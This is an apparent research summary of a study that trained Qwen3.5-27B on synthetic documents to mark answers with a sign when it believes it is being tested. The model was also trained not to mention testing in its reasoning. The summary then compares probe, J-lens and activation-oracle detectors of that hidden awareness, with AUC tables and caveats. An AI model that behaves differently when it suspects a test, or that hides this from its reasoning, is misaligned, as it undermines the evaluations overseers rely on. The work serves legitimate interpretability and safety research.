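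*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, from November 2026, describes a way to label whether a model believes it is being tested without relying on another readout. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers then used the sign as the label. When they told the model in the system prompt that the conversation was not a test, it used the sign in fewer than 1% of answers. When they told it that the conversation was a test, the rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 5% to 94%.

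They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the sign meant. An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table gives the AUC on four sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Best probe | J-lens, Anthropic's words | J-lens, best word list | Activation oracle |
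|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

No method was reliable across all four, and the best results are probably too favourable because the table shows the best of 10 probes and 22 J-lens scores, selected on these same prompts. On BBH, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a detector could do well there without detecting any awareness. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.66 for the best J-lens score and 0.53 for the best probe.

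Anthropic's word pair scored 0.531, little better than chance, compared with 0.853 when scored against the NLAs. The drop shows that agreement with an NLA on one model is a poor predictor of accuracy on another. The earlier agreement may still have been real, because the two figures come from different models and different kinds of transcript.

The sign isn't a perfect measure of awareness either. If the model recognises a test only later, while reasoning, an earlier activation couldn't reveal it. The model also used the sign far more often on prompts that looked like exam questions, but slightly less often on prompts where the original Qwen had suspected that someone was testing its intentions. A detector that correctly picked up that suspicion would score badly here.
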